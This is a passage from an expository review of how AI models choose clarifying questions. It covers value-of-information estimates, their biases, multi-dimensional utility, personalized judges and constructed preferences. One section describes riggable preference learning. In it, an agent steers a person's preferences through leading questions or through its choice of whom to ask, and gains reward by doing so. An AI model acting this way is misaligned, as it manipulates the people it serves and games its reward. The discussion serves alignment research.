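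A VoI calculation chooses the best option several times. Before any answer, the assistant chooses the draft that best suits its sampled hypotheses, and that draft will usually suit them better than it suits users in general. The calculation therefore overstates the value of acting now and understates the value of asking. With five random draws in the 80/20 example, the estimated value of acting now averages 0.814 instead of 0.8, and that of the tone question averages 0.186 instead of 0.2.

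The assistant picks again after each simulated answer, and errors in the scores then make asking look more valuable than it is. This second effect can be larger than the first. Suppose three drafts are equally good for everybody, and the judge's score for each draft and hypothesis has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over four equally weighted hypotheses halves the error to 0.1, so the best draft appears 0.085 better than it is. If an answer shifts the weights to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, the average depends mostly on two scores and its error rises to 0.128. The best draft then appears 0.109 better than it is. The question therefore appears to be worth 0.024, even though no answer could improve the choice.

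Finally, picking the question with the highest estimate biases the assistant towards asking. If five questions are all worthless and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will average 0.058. That is above the 0.05 penalty for asking, so the assistant will often ask a worthless question. With 15 candidates, the average rises to 0.087. In its settings for ambiguous questions, REVOIR compared the best of five candidate questions with a single draft, so it should have had this bias. The bias can't have been overwhelming, since REVOIR asked fewer questions than the versions based on entropy.

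Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. Suppose the true values of questions have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The best guess is then halfway between the estimate and 0.02. An estimate of 0.08 becomes 0.05, which is just enough to offset the penalty.

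The difficulty is knowing what questions are typically worth and how noisy the estimates are. A cruder method is to choose the question with one batch of hypotheses, then re-estimate its value with a fresh batch. Errors in the second estimate didn't affect the choice, so they aren't biased towards making the chosen question look better. Neither method accounts for a preference missing from both batches.

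### Is the ranking enough?

Random errors in the estimates largely don't matter when an assistant is going to ask something anyway, because it only needs to know which question is best. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) gives results for three options at different spacings, again in units of the errors' standard deviation.

| Gap between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
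|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

(An error in the original simulation had given a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1.)

With a gap of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by more than half a standard deviation on average, but the choice is still right almost three times out of four. Wrong choices also matter least when the options are close together. An assistant with a fixed budget of five questions, like BED-LLM in the film test, can therefore tolerate fairly inaccurate estimates.

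An assistant that decides for itself whether to ask, like that of Dong and colleagues, needs accurate estimates of each question's value, because estimates that are too high lead to needless questions even if they rank the questions perfectly. Comparing a quick question with a laborious one also requires more than a ranking.

Missing hypotheses can also change how the questions rank. Suppose 30% of users want tributes from several colleagues, and would score a single speech 0.2 and the tributes 1. The question "One speaker or several?" is then worth about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, more than the original tone question. If no sampled hypothesis includes tributes, every simulated user answers "one", so the question's estimated value is 0 and it ranks last.

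### Who is left out

Users lose most when the model rarely generates preferences like theirs. They answer questions about distinctions that don't matter to them and then receive a draft that suits somebody else. These users vary by model, but they probably include people whose customs or circumstances rarely appear in its training text. For example, a family might expect a prayer at the retirement party, or the colleague might be deaf and want a speech that works well with an interpreter. The same people may be poorly served across many tasks.

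When REVOIR turns its consistency ratings into weights, it can hide the fact that none of its five hypotheses fit a user's replies. If all five are rated 1, each gets a weight of 0.2, the same as if all were rated 9, although the raw ratings would show the poor fit. BED-LLM's filter handles this case better because it rejects hypotheses that fit this badly.

These users also have little effect on average scores. If they make up 5% of all users and get a result worth 0.2 when they could have had one worth 1, the average falls by only 0.04. In the test of ambiguous questions with the small Llama model, REVOIR's best gain over answering at once was 0.058 when users couldn't make corrections. So a method could fail all of these users and still appear to be an improvement. A test in which language models write the users' preferences may contain no such users.

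### Ways to find a missing preference

Asking the model for one varied list takes little computation and reduces repetition, but it makes the weights less realistic. Suppose one of ten hypotheses on the list is that the user wants tributes, and the program weights all ten equally. If asking about tributes would benefit such a user by 0.8, the question's estimated value is 0.08. But if only one user in a thousand wants tributes, its actual value is 0.0008, and the other 999 answer a pointless question. It is better to sample widely and set the weights separately, using records of what earlier users wanted. Without such records, a designer has to choose between overlooking rare preferences and asking every user about them.

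Writing new hypotheses after every answer helps if the answers point towards the missing preference. They often won't, because the assistant chose its questions to separate the hypotheses it already had. A user who wants tributes can answer questions about tone, length and quotations without revealing that preference. In that case, drawing five new hypotheses in each of four rounds is no better than drawing 20 at the start.

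An "other" option lets the user reject all the listed answers. BED-LLM's film test included one, and its filter helps when a user picks it. If every hypothesis gives "none of the above" a probability of, say, 0.02, exact updating would leave their relative weights unchanged, while the filter would reject them all and request new ones. But the answer shows only that the listed options are wrong, and the same model generates the new hypotheses, which may be no better. The option also adds almost nothing to a question's estimated value before it is asked, because no sampled user is likely to pick it.

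A designer can also reserve some probability for unlisted preferences, as Karni and Vierø do. The designer can set this probability by collecting what real users wanted in past conversations and counting how often the sampled hypotheses included something close. A standard statistical shortcut that needs no user data is to take the share of independent samples that occurred only once, which is roughly the chance that the next sample will be new. But this only estimates what the model has yet to write, so a model that always suggests the same three speeches would get a falsely reassuring figure near zero.

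An open question such as "What would make this speech a success for you?" gives the user the best chance to mention something the assistant hasn't considered. REVOIR can score such a question, but it simulates replies only from the sampled hypotheses, so the score leaves out the chance of hearing something new. The designer has to add the value of that chance separately, using the probability reserved for unlisted preferences. Open questions also take more effort to answer, and they help only if the user can put the preference into words and the assistant understands the reply. Asking one early probably makes sense, because the reply can change the hypotheses that the assistant uses to value every later question.

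## Can quality with many dimensions be reduced to one score?

To calculate VoI, an assistant needs a single utility for each draft under each preference hypothesis. But people usually judge a speech on several qualities, such as humour, warmth, length and originality. A judge could score each draft on all four, but the scores must then be combined to identify the best draft. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave this to the language model that acts as judge. The scoring in their breakfast test weighted every preference equally.

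A ranking of the drafts isn't enough either, because the assistant has to know how much better one result is than another. Suppose a daring speech has an even chance of being a triumph, with a utility of 1, or an embarrassment, with a utility of 0. A safe speech has a utility somewhere in between. The assistant should write the safe speech if that utility is above 0.5 and the daring one if it is below.

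### Adding up the dimensions

The simplest way to combine the scores is an additive utility function:

U(a) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is draft a's score on dimension i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that dimension's weight. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for humour, 0.4 for warmth, 0.2 for length and 0.1 for originality, and a draft scores 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.2, in that order. Its utility is 0.15 + 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.73.

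A dimension's weight is the value of going from its worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are. If every draft of a speech lasts between four and five minutes, length should have a small weight, even for a user who would hate a twenty-minute one. So the answer to "How important is length to you?" doesn't give a usable weight unless the user knows which lengths are possible.

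Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard textbook on the subject, gives the condition for adding the scores on separate dimensions into one. This condition, called additive independence, is that a user's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each level on each dimension, not on which levels occur together.

We can test this with two coin tosses. One toss gives either a short speech with jokes or a long speech without them. The other gives either a short speech without jokes or a long speech with them. Both offer an even chance of a short speech and an even chance of jokes, so a user with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. But suppose the jokes liven up a short speech and become tiresome in a long one:

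| | With jokes | Without jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Short speech | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Long speech | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first toss has an expected utility of 0.7 and the second only 0.3. No set of weights can reproduce this table, because jokes add 0.5 to a short speech and subtract 0.3 from a long one. The closest additive fit makes jokes worth 0.1 at either length.

This error can make a useful question seem worthless. Suppose the user will trim or extend the speech to fit the time available, so the assistant only has to decide whether to include jokes. Short and long slots are equally likely. Without asking, the assistant should include jokes, for an expected utility of 0.55. If it first asks how long the slot is, it can include jokes only in the short speech, for an expected utility of 0.70, so the question is worth 0.15. An assistant using the additive fit would include jokes whatever the answer,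 so it would value the question at 0.

Keeney and Raiffa also give a weaker condition, utility independence, under which the user's preferences between gambles on one dimension stay the same whatever the level of the other. If this holds for both dimensions, the utility function needs only one extra term, which multiplies the two scores together. With that term, the function can represent jokes that help a long speech less than a short one. If jokes help one and harm the other, utility independence fails, and the assistant has to score length and jokes jointly.

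Real readers also seem to depart from simple weighted sums. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied 101 readers' judgements of 1,471 stories. They started from the idea that each reader adds up 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and emotional volatility, with personal weights. When they fitted models to each reader's choices, random forests, which allow features to interact, predicted better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. They suggest interactions as a likely reason. However, random forests could also predict better because readers like some features in moderation, and an additive utility function can represent that too if uᵢ is highest in the middle of the range. The result is therefore stronger evidence against straight-line weights than against adding up dimensions.

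### Uncertain wants and uncertain weights

An assistant can be unsure what a user wants on each dimension, or how much each dimension matters relative to the others. In the original speech example, the assistant didn't know whether the user wanted a closing quotation, but it knew that getting this right would add only 0.02.

Suppose instead that the right tone is worth w and the right length 1 − w. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to a comic tone and 0.5 each to short and long. Asking about tone helps the 30% of users who would otherwise get the wrong tone, so it is worth 0.3w. Asking about length helps half of users, so it is worth 0.5(1 − w).

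| Weight on tone (w) | Value of asking about tone | Value of asking about length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The best question changes at w = 0.625. EIG would rank the length question above the tone question at every value of w, since the length question gains 1 bit and the tone question gains 0.88 bits.

If the assistant doesn't know the weight w, it can include w in the preference hypothesis. It needs only the average weight to value these two questions, if the weight is independent of the tone and length the user wants. If w is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the length question is slightly better.

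The assistant could also ask which of the two matters more. This question is worth 0 on its own, because a comic speech of either length remains the best guess whatever the user replies. The reply could still help the assistant choose its next question, but a one-step estimate doesn't include that benefit.

Questions about weights have direct value when no available draft is best on every quality. Suppose the assistant can write a warm but familiar speech, which scores 0.9 on warmth and 0.3 on originality, or a cooler but more original one, which scores 0.4 and 0.8. The user wants as much of both qualities as possible, but the weight on warmth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Either speech has an expected utility of 0.60. Learning the weight before choosing raises this to 0.75, so a question that reveals it is worth 0.15.

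People's weights do appear to differ in this way. The readers in a study by Marco and colleagues fell into two groups. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion.

### When neither speech is better

All of this assumes that the user has a correct set of weights, even if the assistant doesn't know them. A stronger objection is that some users have no rate at which they would trade warmth for originality.

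Philosophers often use a small improvement to argue that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a user thinks that neither the warm speech nor the inventive one is better. The assistant then fixes a clumsy sentence in the warm speech. If the two speeches had been equal, the corrected one would now be better than the inventive one. But the user may reasonably still say that neither is better, in which case the speeches weren't equal before the correction.

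Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such items can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one of Chang's examples, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. A very bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, and a long series of small improvements would turn that sculptor into someone as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), instead explains hard cases by saying that "better than" is vague. On either account, there is no precise weight for the assistant to discover.

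Economists handle such cases by dropping the completeness axiom, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that a person who violates it can still have a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option they prefer. But the function also ranks pairs that the person doesn't, so an assistant with only this function would assume preferences the person doesn't have.

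*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) solves this with a set of utility functions. A person weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. For the two speeches, the set might include every weight on warmth from 0.2 to 0.8. The warm speech is better for weights above 0.5 and the original is better for weights below 0.5, so the user prefers neither. Fixing a clumsy sentence might add 0.02 to a speech's score, but the user would still prefer neither.

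VoI then becomes a range. In the tone and length example, suppose the user's set contains every weight on tone from 0.1 to 0.8. The tone question is worth between 0.03 and 0.24, and the length question between 0.10 and 0.45. If answering a question takes time worth 0.05 to the user, the length question is worth asking under every utility function in the set, but the tone question is worth asking only if the weight on tone is above one sixth. The assistant can't settle this by averaging, because the weights aren't possibilities with probabilities attached. The range may even be too narrow, since a user with no exchange rate between tone and length may not have one between the quality of the speech and their own time.

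The meaning of a reply also depends on whether the user has a definite weight that the assistant doesn't know or has no definite weight. In the earlier example, asking about warmth was worth 0.15 if the user had a definite weight on it. A user who doesn't have one may still answer "warmth, I suppose", and an assistant that treats this as a report of an existing preference will be too confident about every later draft.

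### Deciding without a single score

An assistant can still act sensibly with a range. A cautious rule is to ask only questions that are worth asking under every utility function, which here means asking about length and not tone. But a wide enough set of functions will rule out almost every question. The opposite rule, asking any question that is worthwhile under at least one function, can produce a long questionnaire.

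Wang and Boutilier's regret rule lies between these. If the assistant can ask only one question, the rule selects length, because asking about length loses at most 0.14 compared with asking about tone, while asking about tone could lose 0.42.

The rule can favour a compromise draft, as it did with the warm speech with gentle jokes. A fairly warm and fairly original speech would be a safe choice here, but the user may find it less interesting than either alternative.

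Offering both of the more distinctive speeches avoids this. A user with a definite weight of 0.2 or 0.8 will pick the right one and get the full 0.75, without having to put the weight into words. A user with no definite weight can pick either and lose nothing. The user does have to read a second draft, which takes little time for a speech but a lot for a research report.

An assistant that leaves the choice to the user should at least discard drafts that are worse than another on every dimension. This removes fewer drafts as dimensions are added. If ten drafts have independent random scores on two dimensions, about three will remain on average. With four dimensions, about seven will. The user then has to read most of the drafts or tell the assistant something about their priorities.

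### Ten dimensions and thirty probabilities

Many dimensions also make the belief harder to store. Ten dimensions with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But if the assistant treats the dimensions as independent, it can store a factored belief, which needs only three probabilities per dimension, or 30 in total. A factored belief can represent up to 15.8 bits of uncertainty, compared with at most 2.3 bits for five sampled hypotheses. The successful version of REVOIR in the breakfast test used a factored belief.

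If utility is additive, the 30 probabilities are enough to find the expected utility of any draft, even if the user's wants are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

If the dimensions interact, the correlation between users' tastes does matter. In the earlier example, the satirical song pleased only users who liked both singing and teasing, and half of users liked each. Its expected utility is 0.25 if the two tastes are independent, 0.5 if they always go together and 0 if they never do. A factored belief is the same in all three cases. The designer can instead treat singing and teasing as a single dimension with four combinations, though this makes the list longer.

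Correlations also affect the value of a question when utility is additive. Suppose tone and formality each count for half of the score, and the assistant has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If they are independent, asking about tone is worth 0.25. If instead 80% of users who want a comic speech want informal language, and 80% of those who want a solemn one want formal language, the answer about tone also raises the chance of getting formality right from 0.5 to 0.8. This adds 0.15, for a total of 0.40.

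In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) learn such correlations from other people's preferences. (A cold start is a conversation with a user about whom the assistant has no relevant data.) Their method, CAPE, summarizes each user with a hidden variable and treats the dimensions as independent once that variable is known. In one version, the variable is the user's type. With four types, the ten-dimensional example would need 124 probabilities, 30 for each type and four for the types themselves. Each answer changes the probabilities of the types, which changes the predictions for every dimension. CAPE chooses questions by information gain or by how uncertain the answer is, then predicts the complete set of preferences and passes it to a language model that writes the response.

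CAPE was tested with simulated users who had preferences about how answers to medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions should be explained. For each problem, the belief about the user's preferences covered 15 dimensions, such as humour or formal definitions, but users cared about only two to four of them on average. The assistant asked five questions. Scores are scaled so that a response written without any information about the user's preferences gets 0 and one written with all of them gets 100.

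| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and assumes average preferences | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE did best in every subject with about 12,000 learned parameters, compared with 8 billion in the trained language model. The language model often asked every user the same questions. On the mathematics problems, its next question never depended on the user's last answer.

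However, most of CAPE's score came from knowing what people usually want. The assistant scored 72 to 82 without asking anything, and the five questions added four to six points. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, further questions barely improved on the average. When they kept the correlations but chose questions at random, the assistant needed six questions to match its score with five well-chosen ones. Predicting the preferences it hadn't asked about therefore mattered much more than choosing the questions well.

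This approach needs complete preference profiles from many people on a fixed list of dimensions, which nobody has for retirement speeches. It can also misjudge unusual users. In the tone and formality example, one user in five wants a comic speech in formal language or a solemn one in informal language. For these users, an assistant that treats tone and formality as independent has an even chance of getting the language right, while one that uses the correlation always gets it wrong unless it asks. The scoring in the CAPE test also added up a weighted score for each preference, so the test provides little evidence about users whose preferences interact.

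### Scoring quality for one person

Both the additive formula and the set of utilities depend on someone scoring the drafts, and a language model usually has to do this for a user it can't consult. It can't rely on general good taste, because readers disagree too much. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people chose between pairs of 150-word literary passages, with three people judging each pair. Their average agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If we ignore "unsure" answers and assume choices were evenly split, two readers picked the same passage about 57% of the time.

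Models have trouble predicting even the tastes that readers share. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including stories, poems and advertisements. They screened out errors and large differences in length, and kept only pairs on which at least two of three trained annotators agreed. Four conventional reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, chose the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Fourteen general language models, including leading ones from 2025, averaged 53.9%.

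One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did far better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two others of the same kind scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the first model's success. Accuracy also varied by genre. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poems but only 35% of scripts.

Judges do better with suitable training or when the texts differ more obviously. *LitBench* (Fein and colleagues, 2026) tests models on human preferences between stories. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched those preferences 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. But the preference labels came from Reddit, and the 2025 preprint of *LitBench* reports that people judging newly generated stories disagreed with the trained model about 40% of the time.

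These tests measure agreement with a group, but for VoI the judge has to predict one person's reaction from a description. Chung and colleagues gave language models each reader's answers to a survey about their reading habits and tastes, and the models predicted that reader's choices with 60% to 61% accuracy. When given five of the reader's past choices instead, the models were only 55% to 56% accurate. A small model trained on 90 of the reader's choices reached 75.8%, but this figure is too high because the researchers chose the training checkpoint that scored best on the test data.

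*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulties with chatbot replies. Its 32 annotators chose between two replies or answered "neutral". Models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the answer correctly 45% to 50% of the time without information about the annotator. The best results, 57% to 58%, came from showing a model some of the annotator's past choices and spoken explanations. Averaged over all the set-ups, the method was not clearly better than always guessing the annotator's most common answer.

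People who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially when they judged helpfulness. He and colleagues think a neutral answer can have several causes. Some of these people may have found the replies equally good, while others may have been unable to rank them. A single score treats both as a tie.

Judges are much more accurate when they are given the user's criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer in each pair followed the user's own criteria, and the other was written to avoid them. No model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area without those criteria, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% to 99% with them. Giving general reward models the user's past questions instead made them less accurate than giving them no information about the user.

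This is encouraging for VoI, because the judge in a method like REVOIR always has a preference hypothesis and doesn't also have to infer the user's taste. But human annotators gave the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, so the judge's task was easy. An assistant choosing between two drafts that are both meant to be warm needs to detect much smaller differences.

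Different judges can also reach different conclusions about the same person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a test in which two judge models scored answers by several AI personas on behalf of 1,050 students. The models agreed on a student's favourite persona 79% of the time, so for about a fifth of students the "best" persona depended on the judge.

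An assistant gains less from a user's answer when it is poor at judging which of its drafts is better. Suppose it writes two speeches after the user replies, and one is 0.2 better than the other. A perfect judge would improve on a random choice by 0.10 on average. A judge that is right 60% of the time, about the rate for readers known only through a survey, would improve on it by 0.02.

Even a judge that always picks the better draft could give the wrong VoI. If it scores two drafts 0.51 and 0.49 when the user would score them 0.9 and 0.1, it understates the difference by a factor of 40. The assistant might then decide that asking a question to determine which draft to send isn't worth the user's time. Tests that only count how often the judge picks the better draft can't detect this error. To find it, researchers would have to ask people how much better one draft is than the other, and what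 they would give up to get the better one.

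## What if users discover what they want along the way?

People's answers about what they would give up for a better result depend partly on how someone asks them. This is a problem for EIG and VoI, which both treat θ as a fact that exists before the assistant asks about it and stays the same afterwards. A user who has never thought about the tone of a retirement speech may have no preference to report.

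### Constructed or discovered

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that people often build a preference on the spot when someone asks for it. His best-known evidence is an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, each with an average gain of 9 chips, where a chip was worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

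When the gamblers chose between the bets, the two were about equally popular. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 88% asked more for the one with the big prize, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds.

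People's choices can also conflict with the trade-offs they state when no gambling is involved. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people preferred a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life to a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. So an assistant might infer different weights if it asks a user to choose between two drafts than if it asks how much warmth the user would trade for a shorter speech.

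In the 1970s, the economist Charles Plott co-ran experiments meant to discredit these findings as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) offered a different defence, the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, it holds that people have stable, coherent preferences but may act against them in unfamiliar tasks, and that they discover what they really want with enough experience and incentive.

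Ferreira and Gravel note in *Revealing preference discovery* that the evidence is mixed. Slovic reports that two research teams finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Sugden and several colleagues found that other departures from standard theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the participants needed more practice. *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 2001) therefore works out what an experiment must control for to test the hypothesis.

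Even if Plott is right, few people commission enough retirement speeches to get the practice. They may also stop learning too early. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people spend a budget on fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value to the participant, who saw only a rough guess of that value until they bought some. Participants changed their minds mostly in the early rounds, and often settled without trying every fruit. They tended not to try fruits with discouraging guesses, so they ended up too pessimistic about them. Because the researchers set the values, the experiment shows what would follow from Plott's view, but not whether the view is true. It still suggests caution about a user who always asks for solemn speeches, because they may never have heard a good comic one.

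### A question that creates its own answer

Suppose half of users want a comic speech and half a solemn one. The neutral question "Comic or solemn?" gets an accurate answer 90% of the time and changes nobody's mind. The leading question is "Most people love a funny speech. Shall I write one?" Whatever they wanted before, nine users in ten say yes and from then on really want a comic speech, while the rest say no and really want a solemn one.

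| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent drop in uncertainty | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the earlier preference | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain in utility, judged by the later preference | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gain in utility, judged by the earlier preference | 0.4 | 0 |

The leading question looks better on both measures if the assistant looks only at what users want afterwards. With θ for the earlier preference and θ′ for the later one, the apparent drop is

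H(θ) − E[H(θ′|y)] = [H(θ) − H(θ′)] + [H(θ′) − E[H(θ′|y)]]

The first bracket measures influence, which is 0.53 bits here because the question moves users from an even split to 90/10. The second measures what the assistant learns about the new preference, which is 0.47 bits. Influence can also be negative. A question that makes users aware of several attractive kinds of speech may leave the assistant less sure what they want, so the question may score badly even if it helps them.

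An assistant with a correct answer model for the earlier preferences would avoid this mistake. Both kinds of user say yes to the leading question 90% of the time, so its EIG is 0. The mistake arises if a developer fits the answer model to what users said they wanted at the end of past conversations, or if a program compares uncertainty before and after a reply, as Yang and colleagues' program does.

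*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides a test. An assistant's belief after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, should not depend on which question it asks. The neutral question leaves that average at 50/50 and the leading one moves it to 90/10, so the assistant could steer its conclusions by choosing between them. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

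One example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask tells them. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. In a simulation where banking paid ten times as much, the agent made a detour to ask the mother, although her answer was certain. When both parents would have said "doctor", it asked neither and went straight for the banker's money. An assistant trained for high satisfaction scores could similarly learn not to ask whether the user wants something difficult.

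Passing the test doesn't show that a question leaves users' preferences unchanged. Suppose "The usual jokes, I take it?" irritated users so much that everyone who wanted a comic speech now wanted a solemn one, and vice versa. The average would stay at 50/50 even though every user had changed their mind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, under which what the agent learns must depend only on facts that its actions can't change.

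### Which preference should count?

The most direct fix is to let θ change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions with a probability that each action will change the person's preferences. For the speech, the assistant would need the probability that a user who wanted a solemn speech will want a comic one after the leading question. That probability has to be measured, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which groups of people see differently worded versions of a preference question, one of them neutral. A difference between the groups' answers would show that wording affects what people say, though some may just be agreeing out of politeness.

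Even if we could predict perfectly how a user's preferences will change, we would still have to decide which of them to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them after seeing some. No way of running the system is best by both his original preferences and his later ones.

One answer is to value the result by how the user judges it afterwards. This assumes that people judge better after seeing the result, which is often true, and that the assistant hasn't distorted their judgement. An assistant that can distort it does best by creating whichever preference is easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human ratings comes close to optimizing for this later judgement, since people rate responses after reading them.

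A stricter version would count only judgements that users make under conditions they trust. In an email exchange that Sugden published, Daniel Kahneman argued that people often feel some of their choices come closer to their "true self", such as those they make calmly and with time to think. He accepted that on some questions people have no such feeling and are dumbfounded, and Sugden doubts the whole idea of a true self. An assistant applying the stricter version could wait until the next day to ask users what they think of the speech, which assumes that any undue influence has worn off by then.

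Counting only the original preference gives the leading question a value of 0, but it also gives no credit when users learn something. For example, if a user asks for jokes and then remembers that the colleague is retiring because of illness, the assistant would still aim for jokes.

Another repair is to count only information about preferences that would have formed anyway. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent told to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. For the speech, the target would be what the user would have wanted after working on it alone. Under this repair, the user who remembers the illness gets a solemn speech, and the leading question still has no value.

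This repair assumes that there is a fact about what the user would have wanted without the assistant, and that someone can estimate it. A comparison group of people writing without an assistant would show only what users want on average. Some users come to an assistant because they don't know what they want. If they would never have formed a preference alone, the repair assigns no value to helping them form one, which may be what they came for.

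Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including versions of these, and found that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the user would like at least as much as no intervention, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option. The stakes of a speech are low enough for a rougher solution. The assistant can value each question by both the earlier and the later preference, and avoid questions for which the two values are far apart. In this example, it would ask the neutral question, which is worth 0.4 by either preference.

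### Preferences that are hard to put into words

A user who can't answer a question may still have a settled preference. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and distinguishes three reasons why a request leaves a detail open. Any reasonable choice may satisfy the user, so asking about it is worth nothing. The user may have a specific answer in mind but not have conveyed it, and EIG and VoI were designed for this case. Or the user may be undecided but would accept some options and reject others once they saw them. The preference then forms during the conversation, which raises the concern that the system might influence it. The review found that systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one.

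Information retrieval researchers encountered this difficulty long before language models. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites Taylor (1968) and Belkin and colleagues (1982) to explain why people can't always state what they need. They may not yet understand the need clearly, or they may lack the specialist knowledge to express it.

Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and looked at cases where the researcher rewrote a query after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 final queries, 45% added limits on scope, 37% added technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer, such as its format. A researcher who adds a technical term may have just learned the word for something they wanted all along.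 Whether a researcher who adds a preference about format already had it or formed it on reading the answer can't be determined from the logs.

An assistant can allow for users who can't yet answer a question by including "I don't know" in the answer model. If that reply is equally likely whatever the user wants, it carries no information about their preferences, and the question's EIG is multiplied by the share of users who can answer. A question that would provide 1 bit if everyone could answer it has an EIG of 0.4 bits if only 40% of users can.

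Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions people can answer, using 500 software bug reports from which a model had removed information. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for small, concrete, precise details the user could observe, such as "Which Python version?" Unanswerable ones were more like "What is the optimal version?" By analogy, a user can probably say how long the speaking slot is or which stories are off limits, but may struggle to answer "What register would you like?"

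Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask questions, partly by rewarding it for answerable ones. With its help, a coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 22.4% with no questions. When the model was trained without the answerability reward, the agent solved 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain most of the loss. A simulated user who could see the full report answered the questions, so the test also doesn't measure what real people know.

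### Showing instead of asking

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a personal essay in a "unique tone" but can't say what that means. One draft is too emotional and the next is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that they want something revealing but restrained.

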